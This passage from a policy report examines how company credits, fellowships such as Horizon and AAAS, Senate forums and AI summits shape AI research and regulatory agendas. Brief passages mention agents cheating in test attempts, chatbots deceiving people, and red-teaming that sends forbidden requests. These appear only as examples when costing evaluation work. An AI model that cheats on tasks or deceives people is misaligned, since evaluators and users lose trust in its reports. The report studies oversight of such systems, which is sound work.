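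| Anthropic (AI for Science) | $50,000 per project | 6 months under an earlier $20,000 limit | Science, at first mainly biology |
| Google | $5,000 for faculty, $1,000 for PhD students | 365 days | Any academic field |
| Amazon | $70,000, plus up to $100,000 in cash | Varies | Set by each call for proposals |

OpenAI's credits, like its Safety Fellowship, support work on both sides of the dispute over priorities. Anthropic has a separate programme for safety and alignment research. But the largest recent offers are for using AI to do science, not for studying its risks. Anthropic raised the limit on its science credits to $50,000 and offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. In July 2026 OpenAI announced free access to its most advanced models for 100,000 academics through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026).

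Researchers who join a company's own programme can get far more computing than outside researchers. Anthropic gives its safety fellows about $15,000 worth a month, while OpenAI gives an outside researcher about $1,000 worth for a year.

Google offers credits for academic research in any field, whereas Amazon chooses subjects in advance. University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* (2026) lists the six calls that led to the latest 68 awards: two on security, and one each on AI agents, automated reasoning, cryptography and sustainability. Amazon's awards also include cash, which is unrestricted according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, so recipients can use it to hire people.

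Credits can also get researchers used to a company's hardware. Granted AI, a grants directory, lists an Amazon call for a $110 million credit programme built around Trainium, the company's own AI chip. A student who spends a year writing software for Trainium has a reason to keep renting it when the credits run out.

### The National AI Research Resource

Microsoft's main offer, $20 million in cloud credits, goes through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). This US programme, led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), gives researchers computing, data and models supplied by government and companies. It began as a two-year pilot in January 2024. NSF is now making it permanent, with an operations centre run by supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas (Government Executive, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, 2026). NSF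 counts more than 800 research projects so far.

Some companies chose research subjects even within this public programme. NSF lists up to $1 million in OpenAI credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects. Anthropic offered its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change, a subject with little connection to Claude's risks. Nvidia pledged $30 million in overall support, mostly computing.

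Companies have less say over which projects get into the NAIRR Pilot. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that peer reviewers first judge each proposal, and a committee then matches the successful ones to computers and models. Every supplier has a representative on that committee. Applicants who want only government-funded computing can ask to stay hidden from the companies, which is a useful protection for someone investigating a supplier's product.

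But NAIRR can't make companies keep supplying it. In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". For its largest machines, Microsoft favours projects that can start at once and use the chips fully, according to Microsoft Research's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025). That suits a team training a drug-discovery model better than a team auditing a chatbot for an hour a week.

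Politics also affects public funding. From April 2025, NSF cancelled many grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity, and Government Executive reports that some of them were for work on detecting deepfakes. A researcher who gives up company credits for public ones may become subject to the government's priorities instead of a company's.

### What an award buys

Companies charge for the use of their models by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Prices vary and change often, but if a leading model costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes, a test question of 1,000 tokens with a 500-token answer costs 1.75 cents. At that price, OpenAI's $1,000 buys about 57,000 answers. A team could ask the model 1,000 questions about older job applicants five times each, and run the whole test 11 times.

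Agents are much more expensive to test, because they reread their earlier steps as they work. An agent that reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 during a long task costs $12.50 per attempt, so $1,000 buys 80 attempts. If the agent cheats in 1% of attempts, the team has a 45% chance of seeing no cheating. With $50,000, the team could run 4,000 attempts and expect to see about 40 cases.

Model credits can't pay for training a new model from scratch because they only buy answers from existing models. Cloud credits can, but they cover only part of the cost of even a small model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training data. A small model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 8.4 × 10²² calculations. That takes roughly 58,000 hours on one of Nvidia's H100 chips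 at 400 trillion useful calculations a second, which costs about $175,000 at $3 an hour. Amazon's maximum credit would cover 40% of that and Google's 3%. A team that wanted to learn which training documents cause a behaviour would have to train the model at least twice.

Other studies cannot be done with any amount of credits. OpenAI's list of interests includes how models work "mechanistically", meaning which internal processes produce an answer, but its credits buy access through the API, which returns a model's output and not the internal activity behind it. Anthropic's science credits do not cover unreleased models or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Researchers who want these kinds of access to a company's best model need a separate agreement with the company or a job there.

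### Cheaper questions

Credits lower the cost of some studies but not others. Suppose a foundation spends $40,000 a year on tests of chatbots and $40,000 on interviews with the workers who label training data. Each study costs $20,000, so the foundation funds two of each. If model use makes up half the cost of a chatbot test and a company covers it with credits, the foundation can fund four chatbot tests but still only two interview studies. Chatbot tests rise from half of the studies to two-thirds, though the foundation's priorities haven't changed.

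Research on market power would be at a similar disadvantage, because it depends on contracts, prices and internal records, which credits for the company's model don't provide. The same would be true of research on training data if the company won't release the data.

This tilt doesn't obviously favour research on catastrophic risks over research on present harms. Testing whether a chatbot helps people make viruses costs about as much per answer as testing whether it rates older applicants lower. Credits seem more likely to draw researchers in both areas towards questions they can answer by prompting a model, and away from questions about how companies build and sell it.

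There are exceptions to this tilt. A labour economist could use credits to sort millions of job advertisements, and the nonprofit Ai2 has given NAIRR users a large open set of training data called Dolma. The tilt is also inferred from costs rather than measured. As with grants, measuring it would require the rejected applications, which the companies hold.

### The computing gap

Credits matter more to researchers who have few computers of their own. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated 2012 as a turning point because an image-recognition contest that year unexpectedly showed how well AI trained on graphics chips could work. They used conferences in other areas of computer science to estimate how many AI papers each group would have published without that change.

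Large technology companies published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than this estimate, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divergence partly to computing power, but companies were also hiring professors and collecting private data at the time, which may explain some of it.

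Federally supported computing is still far smaller than industry's. The machines that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 included about 1,360 H100-generation chips for researchers across the country. xAI's data centre in Memphis opened in 2024 with around 100,000. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park promised NAIRR a million H100 hours, equivalent to about 114 chips running for a year.

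A shortage of computing changes what people study as well as how much they publish. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which draws on published work and interviews with AI researchers, found that access to models considerably influenced what they chose to study. Some had dropped projects on behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems because they couldn't get suitable models. This is more direct evidence than the publication counts that access shapes research agendas, though interviews can't show how common the effect is.

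### Testing with permission

METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Anthropic reserves such models for what it calls "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", and an evaluator that loses its partnership can't buy the same access elsewhere. METR still publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, but a less established group might be more cautious about criticising a developer it depends on for access.

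Even testing a public model can put a researcher's account at risk. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, which often involves sending requests that the company forbids. OpenAI and Anthropic both apply their ordinary usage policies to researchers who receive credits. OpenAI lets people appeal if it suspends them by mistake. Anthropic acts when an organisation's requests break the rules too often. It also advises large research programmes to share a single account, so one red-teamer could cause dozens of colleagues to lose access.

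Social media companies have shown how quickly access can disappear. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to track posts, and how X told some academics to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. In another Meta project, researchers waited almost two years for data. They had already published several papers when the data turned out to omit nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the error was deliberate, but outsiders had no independent way to check the data.

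In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. They argued that access programmes are a poor substitute for these protections, partly because companies decide who gets in. More than 100 researchers signed a letter supporting the proposal.

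Supporters also sought an exemption from a US copyright law against bypassing technical locks, so researchers could test generative AI for bias and similar harms. The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. The Copyright Office had advised that the main obstacle was companies' control of their own platforms rather than the copyright law. If so, the exemption would have protected researchers from some lawsuits but not from losing their accounts.

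Voluntary measures haven't changed the credit programmes much either, since OpenAI and Anthropic both hold recipients to their usual rules. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers legal routes to some data from very large online platforms and search engines, but it doesn't cover every AI developer.

### Models that researchers can download

Researchers can download very good models, which is the best argument against worrying about access. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best of these models was about three months behind closed models, which researchers can use only on the developers' terms. Researchers with a downloaded copy can fine-tune it, study its internal activity and send it requests that developers of closed models would forbid, and no company can cut off their access. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a project at Northeastern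 University that will help US researchers explore the internal computations of large language models on public machines.

A three-month lag hardly matters for general questions about how language models behave. Academic papers often take longer than that to come out, and a method for detecting deception that works on a downloaded model may well work on a closed one. This weakens the claim that researchers must stay on good terms with OpenAI or Anthropic to do serious safety work.

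Researchers who use downloadable models still need computers to run them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills the memory of 13 H100 chips. Renting two eight-chip servers at $3 per chip-hour costs about $35,000 a month, seven times Google's largest award to a faculty member. Downloadable models therefore shift some of the dependence from model developers to cloud and chip companies. This may be an improvement, because a paper showing that a chatbot deceives people would harm Nvidia less than OpenAI, but the dependence could affect research on the chip market.

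A downloaded model is also a poor substitute for questions about a particular company. Running one can't show how often people used ChatGPT for fraud last month or what OpenAI did about it, because OpenAI holds those records.

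## Fellowships that place and train AI policy and safety staff

People who test AI models rarely meet the legislators who might regulate AI. A policy fellow works inside a legislator's office and may be the only AI specialist there. As late as October 2026, apparently no member of the US House of Representatives directly employed anyone to work only on AI (Irwin, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, 2026). Outside organizations have offered to provide AI staff at their own expense, which could give them some influence over what Congress worries about.

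Most of the evidence on these programmes comes from journalists. Their articles can show that funders' influence on AI priorities is possible and worth investigating, but not how common it is or whether the priorities would have been the same without the funding. Reporters also tend to pick programmes that look worrying. Their articles are most useful for establishing who paid, where the fellows worked and how everyone involved explained the arrangement.

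### How Horizon began

The best-documented fellowship programme started inside Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2022 Open Philanthropy supported 15 people to work on AI or biosecurity in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks around Washington. The programme cost $2,869,940, according to Open Philanthropy's grant page. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of these technologies.

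Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the project, had worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI and then at a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy largely funded. The fellowship moved to a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Zwetsloot co-founded in 2022 and still helps lead. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the beginning (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023).

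Horizon first gives fellows about ten weeks of part-time training in policy work. Fellows then talk to offices and think tanks that might host them. If a fellow and a host agree to a match, Horizon pays for one or two years of full-time work. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023, and recent graduates earned $70,000. According to Rutgers University, the range advertised in 2026 was $78,000 to more than $190,000. Fortune (2023) explained that a 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies.

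### The charge that fellows changed the subject

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, reported that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on the three to lead on AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

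Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might act on AI only once before losing interest. The concern about distraction depends on this kind of limit on lawmakers' attention. A spokesman for RAND, a think tank with Open Philanthropy funding and Horizon fellows, replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. Analysts may be able to do so, but it is less clear that a Senate committee can.

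The fellowship's money came from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowship a conflict of interest and described it as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That overstates the industry's role, because the money did not come from a company.

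It is also unclear what the companies would have wanted from the fellows. Raji worried that licensing would entrench the leading companies, since few others could meet the requirements. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies and spare smaller developers. The two companies with ties to Open Philanthropy disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to adopt it, while the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

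Zwetsloot said that Horizon pursued no particular policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became independent. However, Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, which said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

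These statements are compatible, because someone can be interested in a risk without believing it is likely. But a programme can influence priorities without testing anyone's beliefs. Horizon's fellows mostly had backgrounds in AI and biotechnology, the two fields that most concerned its funder. An office that wanted help with labour law or housing would have had to look elsewhere. Within AI, the range of subjects was wider than the critics suggested. Zwetsloot's examples of fellows' work included checking AI tools for fairness, which addresses a present harm.

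The host offices gave Politico little evidence that fellows had changed their priorities. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology because the senator sat on a national biotechnology commission. The Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom it later hired, had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and scientific research. Heinrich's office said senior staff always supervised its fellow. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. All these offices had a reason to play down an outside funder's influence, but Young's account suggests that the senator's role on the commission determined what his fellow worked on.

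### Growth, money and criticism from the right

Horizon has grown well beyond its first cohort. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, the charity evaluator Founders Pledge reported that Horizon had placed all of its more than 50 fellows, but thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reports that more than 90% of former fellows have stayed in policy or government. Supporters can call this success at filling a shortage of expertise, while to critics it means that a donor's one- or two-year grant can affect who advises the government for much longer.

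When Politico asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot didn't answer. Tax filings give a partial answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and $100,000 in 2022 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

Most of the other money is harder to trace. Horizon received $6.5 million in 2022 through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and about $11.2 million of the $11.5 million in grants dated 2024 came through three other donor-advised funds. These funds are charities that hold donors' money and pass it on in their own names, so the filings don't identify the original donors. Horizon refuses corporate money, but a person who owns AI shares can still give to it through such a fund.

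In 2025 criticism came from the right, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* linked Horizon to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has put great weight on the risk of AI catastrophe. The article focused on limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. Horizon's profiles described one fellow "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researching them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government.

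Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, also had a Horizon fellow in his office when it drafted letters about the chipmaker Nvidia and China with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. Banks then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped. National security hawks also favour export controls, so Banks could easily have written the bill without a fellow.

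The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon told the newspaper that fellows' work was "entirely driven by their host organization". The profile of the fellow at the Foreign Affairs Committee doesn't contradict this. According to TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, a fellow from that separate programme joined the same committee's majority staff in January 2026, and his interests included export controls. Fellows' topics may depend on the committee they join, regardless of who funds them.

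Horizon has since worked more closely with conservatives. In 2026 it ran a Washington workshop on AI policy with the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation, and some earlier participants had gone on to the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, according to Harvard University (2026). The workshop also covered online child protection, which concerns a present harm.

Another new programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, gives Horizon more say over what its fellows work on. Announced in Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, it sends experienced people to federal offices to work on AI security. According to Opportunity Desk, policymakers had already identified a shortage of such staff. Horizon may therefore be meeting an existing demand, but it chose to fill this shortage rather than one of the government's many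 others.

### Company money through a science association

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress and federal agencies for 50 years, mostly with money from government, foundations and nonprofits. In 2023 it added six fellows to work on AI in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the fellows' funding, according to *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023).

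The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was still advising Microsoft's chief executive as well as OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, Mundie told the head of AAAS that its next regular class would arrive too late for the coming debate on AI laws. AAAS set up the programme in about two months. Mundie wrote to friends who ran technology companies to ask for money, and gave a small amount himself. OpenAI said Mundie hadn't acted on its behalf, and Mundie said the companies hadn't discussed the idea beforehand.

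AAAS gave the companies no say over who became a fellow or where the fellows worked. The fellows went to the offices of Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and to the Senate Banking Committee. Two had worked for large technology companies. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, said technology firms had long used money to try to tilt policy in their favour. Other experts feared that Congress would neglect biased, discriminatory or inaccurate AI systems.

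| | Horizon Fellowship | AAAS AI fellows, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Philanthropy, with seed money from Open Philanthropy | 35% from five technology companies, the rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals |
| Who chose the fellows | Horizon | AAAS |
| Who chose the placements | Fellows and host offices, by agreement | AAAS placed the fellows, with no say for the companies |
| Who chose the field | Open Philanthropy at first, then Horizon | AAAS, at Mundie's suggestion |
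| What fellows worked on | Export controls, biotechnology, semiconductor policy, fairness of AI tools and other subjects | AI policy, with few details from the host offices |

Both programmes kept donors out of individual appointments, where critics looked for influence. But the decision to have AI fellows came before any appointments, and at AAAS it came from a man with ties to two of the corporate funders. That decision set the agenda in a broad sense, since it put AI ahead of other subjects on which senators lacked experts. It doesn't obviously favour catastrophic risks over present harms, because an AI specialist on the Banking Committee might well spend the year on discrimination in lending.

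TechCongress, by contrast, avoids fellowships on specific technologies and treats an applicant who wants to work only on AI as a "red flag", its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon. It started with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman but later stopped taking corporate money. Moore created it because, as a congressional aide, he had to ask a large technology company for help with a technical bill. His experience is the best argument for outside fellows, because an office without its own expert may end up relying on lobbyists. Even a fellow with some conflict of interest could therefore reduce the industry's influence.

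However, the programmes aren't financially separate. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 for the AI fellows, and it has also given $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, which pays for technology staff in federal agencies, and $240,000 to TechCongress, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Heinrich and Rounds each had both a Horizon fellow and an AAAS fellow. So a study that used TechCongress or AAAS fellows as an independent comparison group for Horizon's would be comparing people who share a funder and sometimes an office.

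### Fellowships that companies run themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic run fellowships for safety researchers, and they have much more control over these than the technology companies had over the AAAS fellows. Each company picks the fellows, supplies the mentors and decides which subjects qualify. Giving fellows free computing also favours experiments on models, as giving researchers computing credits does.

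Even so, these fellowships are easier to study than a Senate placement. Each OpenAI fellow has to produce a piece of work, so outsiders could sort whatever the fellows publish by the risk it addresses, then compare the result with OpenAI's published priorities and each fellow's earlier work. It is too early to do this for the first OpenAI fellows, who don't finish until February 2027.

OpenAI's policy grants relate more closely to the arguments in Congress. A grant recipient starts with OpenAI's proposals, even if only to dispute them, rather than with a legislator's problem, as a Horizon fellow does.

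Anthropic's largest fellowship has little to do with safety research. The $150 million programme, Claude Corps, will place 1,000 people with nonprofits for a year to help them use AI (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*). That is $150,000 per fellow, including the costs of supporting the hosts. At least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free Claude credits. CodePath, a nonprofit that helps low-income students into technology jobs, manages the programme, which Anthropic plans to evaluate after a year.

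Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, objected that AI companies can't be responsible for their own regulation or for defining their duty to the public. Claude Corps doesn't ask its hosts for a view on regulation, and many hosts, such as a network that works on young people's economic prospects, may never have taken a position on it. But in their study of corporate donations, Bertrand and colleagues found that nonprofits were more likely to comment on the same federal rules as a company after receiving its money. Researchers could compare Claude Corps hosts with nonprofits that applied for a fellow but didn't get one, to see whether the hosts start commenting on AI rules and which harms they mention.

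### Building a community

Fellowships also help create a supply of people who see AI safety as a career. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future formed a community with shared ideas about which problems matter and what counts as good evidence. In the paper's account, online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions reinforce one another. Someone might learn about a risk on a forum, enter a contest to write about it and then get a job working on it, where they help recruit others.

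Horizon fits part of this description because it offers workshops, career coaching and an online guide to policy jobs as well as fellowships. The process resembles models of industrial selection, in which a field changes mainly because of who joins it.

But most professions, including the study of discrimination by algorithms, grow through training, prizes and mentors. Ahmed and colleagues' work is a qualitative account of how one community developed, so it can't show how large that community would have become with less money. As AI systems improved, the risks might have attracted many of the same people anyway.

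### Bills and memos

No public record yet shows that a fellow caused an office to put catastrophic risks ahead of present harms. Blumenthal's office had a fellow from OpenAI, and he proposed licences. Banks's office had a Horizon fellow, and he proposed a bill on chips. Neither office has said that the fellow worked on the proposal. The fellow at the Foreign Affairs Committee supported export controls, but nobody has shown that the committee would otherwise have worked on something else.

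The best-documented case in Politico's October report involves Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who wasn't a Horizon fellow. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed plan for AI licensing to members of a network of policy groups. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already seen it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million that month for research on risks from advanced AI. RAND said the plan was an unfinished draft and that the money did not affect its recommendations.

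Alstott later testified to a Senate panel about existential risks. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is better evidence of influence on a legislator than anything in the public record about the fellows, although "underscored" suggests Romney was already afraid. The email shows that staffers received the plan but doesn't show whether any of them acted on it.

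Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection would test how a fellowship affects the fellows. To test its effect on Congress, researchers would need to compare offices that got an AI fellow with offices that asked for one but found no match, because offices that ask are probably already interested in AI. Suppose catastrophic risks are the subject of a quarter of each group's AI bills and letters before the fellows arrive, and of half two years later. The comparison would then give no evidence that the fellows increased attention to catastrophic risks, whereas looking only at the offices with fellows would suggest that they had doubled it.

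Horizon and AAAS would have to share their matching records for such a study, including which offices they turned away. Bills and letters are public, but much of a fellow's work is unsigned memos and conversations, so host offices would also need to let researchers see old memos. An office might also go unmatched because it wanted a fraud specialist and none of the fellows was one. Researchers would need to know what each office had asked for, or they could mistake a shortage of fraud specialists for an effect of the fellowship.

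## Roundtables, summits and consultations: who attended, who paid and what was discussed

Policy fellows' memos usually stay private, but governments often publish the guest lists and conclusions of their meetings on AI. Paying for a meeting, being invited to it and shaping its conclusions are separate, so a long list of company guests doesn't prove that companies controlled the meeting, though critics tend to treat it as proof. A company can pay for a conference that rejects its proposals, or supply half of the final text without paying anything. The study of the judges' economics course tracked individual judges for years and showed that attending a sponsored event can change decisions. Most of the evidence on AI meetings, by contrast, consists of guest lists, published texts and attendees' complaints.

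### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with outside groups, and promised it money and researchers. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat (2020). That month the digital rights organisation Access Now resigned after about a year as a member.

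In its resignation letter, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not seen the partnership change companies' attitudes. It also wanted a complete ban on facial recognition and similar tools for mass surveillance, and had concluded that the partnership would never support one.

The companies' founding role and the nonprofit majority are well documented, but the claim that companies limited the partnership's conclusions comes from one departing member with a strong position of its own. Both sides agreed that facial recognition deserved attention but disagreed about the remedy. A group that seeks agreement between companies that sell a technology and campaigners who want to ban it is unlikely to endorse a ban, even if more nonprofits join and no company threatens to withdraw its money.

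### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer and Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums". Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests. The senators chose the guests and moderated the forums, so any influence companies had came mainly through invitations and what the guests said, not through paying for the event. Three of the four senators had outside-funded policy fellows in their offices, though.

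*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists the guests at each forum. About 60% of the 22 people at the first forum were public figures from well-known technology companies, including Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Later forums were more mixed. Over the first six forums, 44 of the 108 guests came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia.

Most senators heard from a less balanced group than these totals suggest. More than 65 senators went to the first forum, where company leaders dominated. Apart from the hosts, only two senators attended any part of the eighth, on catastrophic risks, and five attended any part of the ninth, on national security. The ninth was also unbalanced, with only two civil society groups and one union among its 21 guests.

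Only the eighth forum concentrated on catastrophic risks, while others covered jobs, discrimination, elections, privacy and copyright. This choice of subjects doesn't suggest that catastrophic risks crowded out present harms. Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking each guest for their estimated probability of doom. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. This is one guest's account, but it conflicts with the theory that the industry promotes fear of catastrophe to distract from its present conduct.

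In May 2024 the four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap for legislation that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation outside defence. After the second forum, Schumer had told reporters that participants wanted "at a minimum $32 billion" (Axios, 2023). The proposal didn't originate at the forums, though they may have helped advance it. The roadmap credits the figure to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which published its final report in 2021. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired that commission and was a guest at two of the forums.

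The roadmap was much vaguer about discrimination. It acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact" and encouraged committees to explore how AI might affect groups differently. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected responses from several former guests. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, who had spoken at the elections forum, said the roadmap raised civil rights issues without proposing any serious steps to address them. Law professor Spencer Overton counted only three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix.

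The senators made stronger recommendations on other present harms than on bias. They encouraged committees to write laws on AI-generated child abuse material, consider protecting children online and look for ways to deter fraud against older people. Overton suggested that weak language on bias might have been necessary for the parties to agree. That explains the difference at least as well as company pressure does, since protecting children divides the parties much less than discrimination law does.

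The directors of the AI Now Institute had a different criticism, calling the forums "a stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for regulation. If they are right, the companies gained from the delay regardless of which risks the guests discussed.

### Witnesses at Senate hearings

Congressional hearings are public, but committees choose who testifies. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted short passages by theme and identified three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies' lead in AI protects American values.

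Leach argues that these ideas about future benefits, rather than fears of future disasters, pushed present harms aside, because the promise of curing cancer makes today's discrimination or energy use seem acceptable. Senators also tended to drop the witnesses' caveats. Altman testified that OpenAI's systems couldn't yet help cure cancer or tackle climate change, but at the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

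Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but industry's share depends on who is counted. The text of the study gives ten industry participants out of sixteen, while its appendix lists 21 witnesses, of whom eight are classed purely as technology industry, three as a mix of industry and research, and two as former industry staff. Using the appendix, industry's share is 38% if only the first group is counted and 62% if all three are, although the third group includes former employees who had come to criticise the companies.

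The study is also better at showing that people shared an idea than at showing where they got it. For example, Leach notes that both Nvidia's William Dally and Senator Cory Booker said the AI genie is out of the bottle. Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Both men may have been repeating a cliché. A stronger test would compare what each senator said about AI before and after hearing the witnesses.

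### Four AI summits

Governments have held four global AI summits since 2023. The attendance figures in the table come from *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), except Seoul's, which comes from Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. The last column summarises official statements for the first three summits, and the programme and public speeches for New Delhi.

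| Summit | Attendance | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 100 participants | Misuse and loss of control of the most advanced AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries | Severe risks, alongside innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | Over 1,000 participants | Access to AI, jobs, market concentration and sustainability |
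| New Delhi, February 2026 | 600,000 recorded participants | Innovation, growth and national control of AI |

The British government hosted the Bletchley summit and decided whom to invite. The attendee list in its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 from industry. Some of the labels are debatable. The list puts the Partnership on AI and Cohere for AI, the research arm of an AI company, under civil society, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, under industry.

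The summit's attendee list includes prominent critics who work on present harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade unions. Britain's Trades Union Congress helped organise an open letter, published by the Open Rights Group as *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, which said the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". The summit roughly balanced industry and outsiders but left out people with a direct interest in one of the main present harms.

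The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments signed, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and gave less space to bias, privacy and disinformation. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to publish plans for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. The AI Now Institute (2026) objected that such commitments cover "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and offer much less on labour, competition and children's safety. The Seoul commitments are the summit evidence that best fits the charge that companies prefer to discuss catastrophic risks, although the host governments had already chosen that focus.

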